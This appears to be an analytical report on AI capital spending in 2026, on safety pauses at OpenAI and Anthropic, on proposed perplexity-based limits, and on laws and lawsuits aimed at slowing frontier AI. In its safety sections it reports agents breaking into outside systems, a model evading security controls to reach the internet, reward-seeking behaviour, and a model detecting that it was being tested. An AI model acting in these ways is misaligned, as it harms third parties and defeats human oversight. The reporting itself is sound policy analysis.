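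Together the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the second quarter. They had spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of the year, so their full-year forecasts left roughly $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter. At that level, spending would hardly grow from the third quarter. That may only reflect late deliveries and cautious forecasts, and Business Standard puts the companies' combined fourth-quarter guidance higher, at $232 billion.

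These forecasts came before the 5 November sell-off, and the next ones aren't due until late January. Alphabet has promised a significant increase for 2027 but has yet to give details. UDN puts the figure above $300 billion. On 27 November, JM Financial still projected strong growth for the four companies. Only Oracle has forecast a decline. It expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in its 2029 financial year, which begins in June 2028. After that, it intends to pay for growth without outside money.

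After the sell-off, on 10 November, CoreWeave raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $2 billion, making the range $37–39 billion. CoreWeave (2026) reported that it had contracted for over 900 megawatts of additional power during the third quarter, bringing its total above 4.6 gigawatts. It also reported that its contracts with customers had grown from $104 billion to $132.5 billion.

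Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates. CoreWeave's interest expense is already four times its operating income. Its chief executive expects customers' advance payments and partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending in 2027. Lenders have therefore made CoreWeave more dependent on its customers and suppliers, but so far they have not made it build less.

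CoreWeave also said that rents for its older chips had risen 30–50% in a quarter. It has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's heavy spending on short-term compute also suggests that chips were scarce.

Chip orders are harder to observe. Data centres supplied about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October, and the company called its new Vera Rubin system its fastest launch yet, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia stock surges 33% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (2026). But customers had placed the orders behind these results long before November. On 1 December Nvidia's finance chief said the company's growth plans were intact. The same day, shares in the data-centre company Hut 8 jumped after it agreed a $7.2 billion lease with a frontier AI developer.

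Data-centre projects have run late. CNA saw hints of delays and slower spending in the hyperscalers' results, and Sterling describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses until electricity is available. A company with unused chips may well postpone its next order, which would look to outsiders much like a loss of confidence.

The evidence reaches the first rung of the financial ladder, a price correction, which was severe for chipmakers and neoclouds. The spending data show no investment contraction, but one would take time to confirm. The four companies spent about $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so even if they cut spending by a third from its third-quarter level, they would still spend more in early 2027 than a year before. Two consecutive quarters of year-on-year decline are very unlikely to appear before the July 2027 results. Comparing each quarter with the one before it would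 give an earlier signal.

### A mini-bubble or the first domino?

Mackintosh thinks a "mini-bubble" in data centres and chips has burst, but that it isn't yet clear what will happen to AI shares as a whole. He says much of the sell-off reversed a brief frenzy. Micron's shares nearly quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half their value, and CoreWeave's fell back to roughly their 2025 listing price. A sector whose share prices double and then fall 43% is still up 14%.

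He compares the falls with those of 2000. Intel fell 60% from its high by the end of 2000 and 64% in 2026. Oracle fell 37% and 60% over the same periods. The comparison is limited because it includes only companies that survived the dot-com crash, and its 2000 figures stop at the end of that year. Cisco had already fallen by half by then, and it halved again in the first three months of 2001.

Jared thinks the neoclouds may be the first to fail, because they were the weakest borrowers. He and Mackintosh agree on most of the facts, and Mackintosh also worries that falling share prices could reduce investment, which would weaken suppliers and reduce demand further. They differ mainly over whether the damage will spread, and Jared sees a good chance that it will. He also warns against trusting early rebounds. About six months into the dot-com bust, the market had climbed almost back to its peak,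 but it then fell for two years.

Two investors are more optimistic. Cathie Wood of ARK Invest argues that shortages of power and chips will force companies to spend more carefully, which will make the boom last longer. She noted that the cost of insuring technology companies' debt had fallen slightly after the election. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors told Moran that the market is shifting from investing in "compute at any cost" to valuing what the compute achieves. That would explain why Anthropic could sell shares at a high price while its suppliers' shares were falling. But Anthropic needs those suppliers to keep building, so its share price and theirs can't diverge for long.

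Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, expects rising interest rates to end the boom. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) summarises his October essay. He thinks AI shares are overpriced and too widely held, and that the industry has invested and borrowed too much. He also thinks large US government deficits have propped up corporate profits and hidden the danger. If bond investors demand higher rates to lend to the government, borrowing will cost AI companies more too.

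The mini-bubble reading best fits the evidence up to early December, because the shares that had risen fastest lost the most and the hyperscalers kept spending. Sharma's argument is the most useful guide to what could change that. It fits CoreWeave's troubles in October, which came before both the election and the Nvidia crisis, and on 1 December traders had almost fully priced in a Federal Reserve rate rise the following week.

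Share prices could also affect the hyperscalers' budgets more directly than they did in January 2025. Business Standard reported that Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta was considering raising $95 billion. After a 13% fall in its share price, Alphabet would have to sell 15% more shares to raise the same amount, which would further reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company. If they objected, Alphabet could borrow more or build less.

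A contraction that starts before the end of 2027 is therefore a serious possibility, but continued growth looks more likely. Much of the spending is under contract, customers are still short of chips, and even Oracle doesn't plan to cut back until 2028. The forecast would change if the hyperscalers lowered their 2027 plans in January because they lacked money or customers. Another reduction caused by late deliveries would be much weaker evidence of a contraction.

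## What have AI companies slowed for safety's sake?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training for safety reasons in 2026. The pauses with clear dates lasted weeks, and each company could end its own whenever it liked. The pauses delayed particular models, but frontier AI kept advancing.

Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got into computer systems without permission, usually during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September. In the best known, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

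### What stopped, and for how long?

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra is OpenAI's most capable line of models. Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| When | Company | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length | Resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Sales of other Claude models | Safety | About 4 months | Yes |
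| Summer | Anthropic | External cyber tests and some riskier reinforcement learning | Other training and releases | Security and alignment | Several weeks for the training | Apparently, for the training |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for coming releases, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Sales of existing models | Stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August | Yes |
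| From late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Releases of cheaper models | A model reached the internet without permission | Unclear | Apparently, by mid-November |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Shelved | No, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and sales | Security and alignment | At least 6 weeks | Due in January |
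| November | Anthropic | General release of some frontier models | Sales of existing models | Better detection of misuse | Open-ended | Not yet |

Meta also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. The Press Trust of India reported that it covered training, testing and any use of tools by the company's most capable models. An internal model had got around security controls to reach the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The company could hardly have prepared for that launch without testing the model and letting it use tools, so the pause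 probably ended, at least in part, within about eight weeks.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model they eventually got, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

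It is harder to tell whether the extra weeks made the model safer. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi calls it "pretty misaligned" and complains that it pursues whatever an automated grader would reward and strays beyond its task. Those complaints don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra has the same fault that stopped its predecessor, but they suggest that OpenAI went ahead without solving a wider problem.

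Most ordinary work continued throughout. Greg Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that OpenAI paused only a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its stock-market listing. The Washington Post said the same of the leading companies in general, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

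Anthropic was also speeding up, despite its summer pauses. In the autumn, METR examined the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that it was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. Anthropic might have gone faster still without the pauses.

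### What is Anthropic doing by itself?

Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but expected progress to "still seem fast". He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, combined proposals for legislation with steps that Anthropic was already taking. Most prominently, Anthropic was postponing its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, which is 6% to 12% of the year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work fell short by January.

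He considers six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. But the delay sets Anthropic back less than six weeks, because its smaller-scale research continues, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* notes. Researchers can keep testing ideas on small models through December. If some work, the January run will use better training methods than the November run would have.

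In its October prospectus, Anthropic put the delay at "more than a month". In a passage that thezvi quotes, it also told investors that the call to pace the frontier in Amodei's essay "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

Anthropic's staff moves may outlast the delay to its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including senior team leaders, are now moving too. Anthropic has also begun to assess whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training, which could delay later models as well.

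Much of the remaining work is meant to prevent theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and started replacing outside software with its own. A company with no interest in safety would also want to protect its weights, since a thief would get the results of billions of dollars of training. So this work is weaker evidence of sacrifice for safety than the transfer of researchers.

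### How would the 14-day wait work?

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work can start as soon as the company clears the model for internal use. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

At present the rule should slow Anthropic only slightly, because its researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the new model's advantage over it for two weeks. The rule would matter more if AI systems came to do most of the research and each generation were needed to build the next. A 14-day wait would then lengthen a six-month cycle by about 8% and a one-month cycle by almost half. However fast the AI worked, the wait would limit such a chain of models to at most 26 generations a year. This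 is presumably why Amodei, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The limit depends on how Anthropic distinguishes a model that advances the frontier from a modest update, and capability research from safety research. A company could make many modest updates. Anthropic's alignment work includes improving its reinforcement learning environments, which can also make a model more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research.

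### What happened to earlier promises to pause?

Anthropic once made a firmer commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic* explained in 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition makes competitive pressure a reason not to pause, so a pause is least likely when the race is closest, which is when companies have the strongest incentive to cut corners.

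Altman also criticized these policies in September, saying that they concentrated on the release of finished models and gave too little attention to development, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. This earlier check makes sense after incidents during testing and training, but OpenAI still decides whether its own argument is good enough.

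AI companies' written policies have been a poor guide to what they do. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic postponed a pretraining run, although no incident had forced it to. Another chief executive, or the same one facing closer competition, could decide differently under the same policy.

### Could companies agree on a limit?

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on a limit for their models and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested basing the limit partly on log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

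A language model works through a passage one token at a time, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Let p(i) be the probability it gave to the token that actually appeared in position i, and let N be the number of tokens. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)]

Suppose a passage has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −3.22. The log-perplexity is the negative of their average, 1.07, and lower is better. Most of it comes from the third token, which had the lowest probability. Raising e to the power of 1.07 gives a perplexity of 2.9, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

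Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on part of its codebase that it had kept out of training. The table's perplexity column is calculated from those scores, assuming they use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
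| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The gap between the mathematics model and the future window is 0.06 to 0.08, close to the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki expects something important to appear in that window but says he doesn't know what. Nobody predicted which abilities would emerge at the earlier scores either. thezvi adds that the models were improving in many ways at once, so the pattern doesn't prove that better prediction caused the jump in mathematics.

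As a condition for going further, Pachocki suggested developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (people or other AI systems reading the reasoning a model writes out). Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he didn't say where the first limit should be or when it would start. Altman endorsed the idea the same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. He and Brockman returned to it on 30 November in an essay on keeping superintelligence under human control. The essay didn't settle who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

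### Would a perplexity limit work?

One difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models might predict the same 4,000-byte file equally well, with the logarithms in the formula adding up to −800 for each. If one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,250, the first model scores 0.80, while the second scores 0.64 and appears to have already passed through the 0.68–0.70 window. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a carelessly set limit would stop Anthropic first.

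Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested solving this problem by measuring bits per byte, because the number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on how anyone splits it. Both models in the example would then score 0.29.

The choice of test data is harder to fix. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes OpenAI's test set as a fixed snapshot of company code, which outsiders can't normally use to check the scores. A model trained on a lot of similar code could also do well on it without being better at anything else. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable only because OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the test and both companies use the same tokenizer. A public test would be fairer, but its contents could end up in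 training data.

A limit would also give companies a reason to want bad scores. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. For instance, a company could train the model to do badly on text that resembles the test. Davidmanheim agreed that sabotage would be easy, but still thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives. Inspectors would probably need to see how a company trained its model, as well as the score.

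The most serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Reasoning training makes a model far more capable without improving its score, as Pachocki acknowledges. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, it might have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but allowed most of the progress of those years.

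The perplexity limit would have more effect now, because OpenAI's pretraining scores have improved quickly in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mainly to earlier research and investment in compute, and partly to automation. He thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Unlike a count of researchers or experiments, a perplexity limit would catch those advances even if no human had worked on them.

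Even then, the right limit would be hard to choose. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable and nobody knows how much, so the same limit could be strict or lenient. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's test is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error. If the lowest possible score is 0.30, the same step removes only 13%.

Stein-Perlman objects more broadly to any cap on finished models, because researchers could keep improving their algorithms beneath the cap, then advance rapidly once it was lifted. He would rather limit compute or delay the use of new models. Pachocki's proposal also mentions "other measurements", so companies could combine perplexity with tests of finished models and limits on compute.

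As of early December, no company had agreed to a specific limit. Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI, but Anthropic had not published comparable scores. thezvi suspects this is partly because of securities law, since Anthropic is in a post-listing quiet period until 14 December. Whether it publishes scores after that date will be a small but useful test of its interest in common limits.

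### Can one company hold back alone?

OpenAI presents competition as the main reason for common limits. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman said the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises their argument that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind.

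Whether such standards would be enough depends on what companies want. Some may prefer to wait if they know that everyone else is waiting, and shared measurements and outside inspectors could reassure them. But a company that expects an enormous prize for finishing first may prefer to race even when its rivals have stopped, and it would need to face a penalty for racing. OpenAI assumes the first, more hopeful case when it complains about not knowing what its rivals do.

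An early example supports the pessimists. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway. TIME wrote that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut".

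The 2026 cases are more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back without a binding agreement, so it is not literally true that no company can do so alone. Investors did not clearly punish them either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

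Not every rival stopped releasing frontier models after a similar incident, however. Google had disclosed break-ins by its own model in September, but it still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back.

These cases fit a narrower version of the argument, that a company can hold back for about as long as its lead lasts. The Mythos delay is the longest in the table, and Anthropic had a lead of months. OpenAI's two training pauses with known end dates were much shorter, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest run. It is too early to say whether Anthropic would extend its current delay if a rival pulled clearly ahead in January.

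A single company has little room for a long slowdown. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. His group, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he and Lifland agree that voluntary restraint by individual companies is not enough.

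## Could governments or courts force a slowdown?

As of early December 2026, the European Union can order a company to take a dangerous model off the European market, but no law written for frontier AI in the EU or the United States lets a regulator stop a training run. A federal law granting that power is unlikely to take effect before 2028, because President Trump can veto it. Courts could act sooner, and several states have asked them to, but a judge is much more likely to order better safeguards than a freeze.

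### Which rules can stop a model?

Most AI laws so far require companies to file reports, and a company that files them can keep training whatever they contain. A rule slows AI directly only if it lets someone refuse permission. The table shows whether the main laws, the White House accord and two proposals by Dario Amodei do that.

| Rule | Status | Reporting or audits? | Power to stop a release? | Power to stop training? |
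|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Yes | Yes, in the EU | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in early 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Yes, voluntarily | No | No |
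| Amodei's June plan | Proposal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amodei's November plan | Proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU has the strongest powers of any government in the table. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold frontier models passed years ago. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

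But the Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep training its successor in Texas. Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in 2023, with no visible effect on OpenAI's research. The exemption may also protect companies whose models misbehave during tests. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that hacked outside organisations, and that legal experts disagree over whether the Act applies.

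The three state laws are weaker. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* classes them all as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

California and New York both came close to banning the release of dangerous AI models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it removed before the law was final. Such bans can therefore pass a legislature, but governors have been reluctant to accept them.

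The White House accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit, though Trump called it "morally binding". He signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor who finds a serious problem can tell the board but can't halt the work. The accord could still matter in court, because a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. California already makes a similar argument about OpenAI's safety promises.

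### What did the midterms change?

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027. They won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Two Senate races were still undecided the morning after the election, so they could win up to 56 seats there (The Tribune, *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*).

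Democratic majorities in both chambers would be enough to bring a bill to a vote but not to make it law. Most major bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster (a minority's power to block a vote), as Hindustan Times' *Trump's tariffs, healthcare cuts face fresh scrutiny after Democrats' election sweep* (2026) explains, so Democrats would need four to six Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require 11 to 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives if everyone votes. A Democratic majority could abolish the filibuster for legislation without Republican votes, but the president could still veto the bill.

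Trump has said he will become "Mr. Veto", but also that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The election gives him only a modest reason to make a deal on AI, because the campaign was mostly about living costs and corruption. However, a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by NDTV (2026) found that 73% of Americans think technology companies have done too little to prevent harm to society, and that a bipartisan majority supports stricter regulation.

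The new majority can investigate without Trump's signature. Committee chairs can subpoena documents and make executives testify. They may uncover evidence for the people suing the developers, but they can't stop a training run this way.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in June, but it never got out of committee. Like every bill Congress hasn't passed, it expires when the next Congress takes over. She can reintroduce it, and a Democratic House might pass it, but it has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump is president.

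A testing bill has a better chance of passing. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme and fine them at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying. It would not block every model that does badly on the tests, but Congress could add that power later.

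Trump also wants Congress to override state AI laws, which he can't repeal by executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a plan to suspend state AI regulation, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge the state laws in court. A plausible bargain would replace the state laws with one national standard and add mandatory federal testing. Legislators could attach it to a bill that Trump needs, such as the spending bills due by October 2027 or the annual defence bill, which usually passes in December.

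If that happened, an agency would still need staff and test standards before it could block anything. A binding federal limit therefore couldn't realistically take effect before the first half of 2028, and only then if Trump agrees. Without his agreement, supporters would have to wait for a new president in January 2029, and the limit would probably take effect in late 2029 or 2030. The investor Ritesh Malik told NDTV that he doesn't expect sweeping new laws before 2029, and that seems more likely than a limit in 2028.

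A catastrophe could greatly shorten this timetable. The Patriot Act became law within 45 days of the September 11 attacks. But a president can obstruct a law after it passes by appointing officials who don't use it. A power to block training would have done little in 2026 if held by an administration that did not want to slow AI.

A state might force a slowdown before the federal government does. If California's legislature passed a new version of SB 1047 in 2027 and the governor signed it, the law would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. The Justice Department would almost certainly challenge it in court, and the case could take years.

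### What does Amodei want Congress to pass?

Amodei's proposals became much stricter during 2026. In June he wanted the United States to regulate frontier models like aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would have to pass independent tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, because officials could use this power to help a favoured company.

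By November he wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well. As Mathur reported, companies would have to assess the risks before starting either. Government agencies or licensed private testers would check models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. If a model crossed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security, the company could not train or deploy it.

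The change makes sense after a summer in which models broke into other companies' systems during tests. A rule about releases would have applied too late to prevent those break-ins, and it would do little about recursive self-improvement, which doesn't depend on a release.

A government's power to force a slowdown depends much on whether developers must prove their models safe or regulators must prove them dangerous. An aircraft manufacturer must show that its plane is safe before selling it. Under Amodei's June plan, by contrast, the government could act if it found the risk unacceptable. The difference matters when tests are inconclusive, as they often are with the best models. 80,000 Hours says that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. A rule requiring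 developers to prove safety would have stopped the release, but one requiring regulators to prove danger might not have.

Amodei also wants to require by law a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build its successors, up from the 14 days in Anthropic's trial. If each generation were needed to build the next, the longer wait would allow at most four to six generations a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait.

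This rule would be harder to enforce than a ban on releases. A model's release is public, but only someone inside the company can see which model its researchers are using, so enforcing the waiting period would depend on the embedded evaluators.

### Could a judge order a freeze?

Four sets of plaintiffs have asked courts to restrict AI development. The table shows where each case stood in mid-November.

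| Who is suing | Whom | What they want | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | No new models without independent safeguards and approval | Sued in June, asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, still waiting for a decision |
| Eight states | OpenAI | Penalties, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | Sued in October |
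| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | No model more capable than the company's best current one | Sued on 12 November |
| California | OpenAI | Changed practices, and surrender of profits from the risky ones | Sued on 16 November |

The nonprofits, which include the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, want the most. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reported that they want the court to forbid all five companies to develop or deploy anything better than what they already have. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid business practices that break some other law. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating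 a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the health, safety or comfort of a whole community.

Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. In 2025, for example, Amodei put the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI at 25%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Such statements help to show that the companies knew of the danger, but no California statute forbids building a better model.

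An early injunction would be hard to get even if that theory were sound. A California judge would consider how likely the nonprofits were to win and which side would suffer more while the case continued. Private plaintiffs under this law must also have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to fight the practice, so the nonprofits may qualify. If they won an injunction, they would normally have to post a bond to cover the companies' losses in case it proved wrong. The companies could keep selling their current models during a freeze, but even a small share of their revenue would be more than most nonprofits could guarantee.

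California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has an easier task because he doesn't have to show a loss or post a bond. Once he shows that he will probably win, courts also presume that the public would suffer more without an injunction. His case is also more specific. He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, which made the break-in at Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that he has singled it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

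But Bonta is asking for less than the nonprofits are. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a request for an order to change OpenAI's practices, not a ban on better models. A freeze could also cost the state a lot of money. California companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

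Florida's motion is the most advanced. Engadget reported in *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, quotes OpenAI's own calls for a slowdown and says the company has asked the government "to tie them to the mast". His main difficulty is that the Florida law he relies on provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* that such an order could control model development elsewhere.

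OpenAI announced its September pause on a Friday and Uthmeier filed this motion the following Monday, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The pause was therefore not a response to the motion, although some reports made it look that way. The pause gave OpenAI a reason to tell the judge that nothing was urgent, but that argument weakened when the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

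As a rough guess, there is a 1% or 2% chance that a court freezes all five developers before the end of 2027, and perhaps a 5% chance that some court halts OpenAI's training, even briefly. An order or settlement that gives an outsider some control over OpenAI's safety practices is much more likely, at around one in three. As a precedent, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its safety committee could halt releases. A settlement that extended this power to training and gave it to someone outside the company would be a binding limit, though only on OpenAI.

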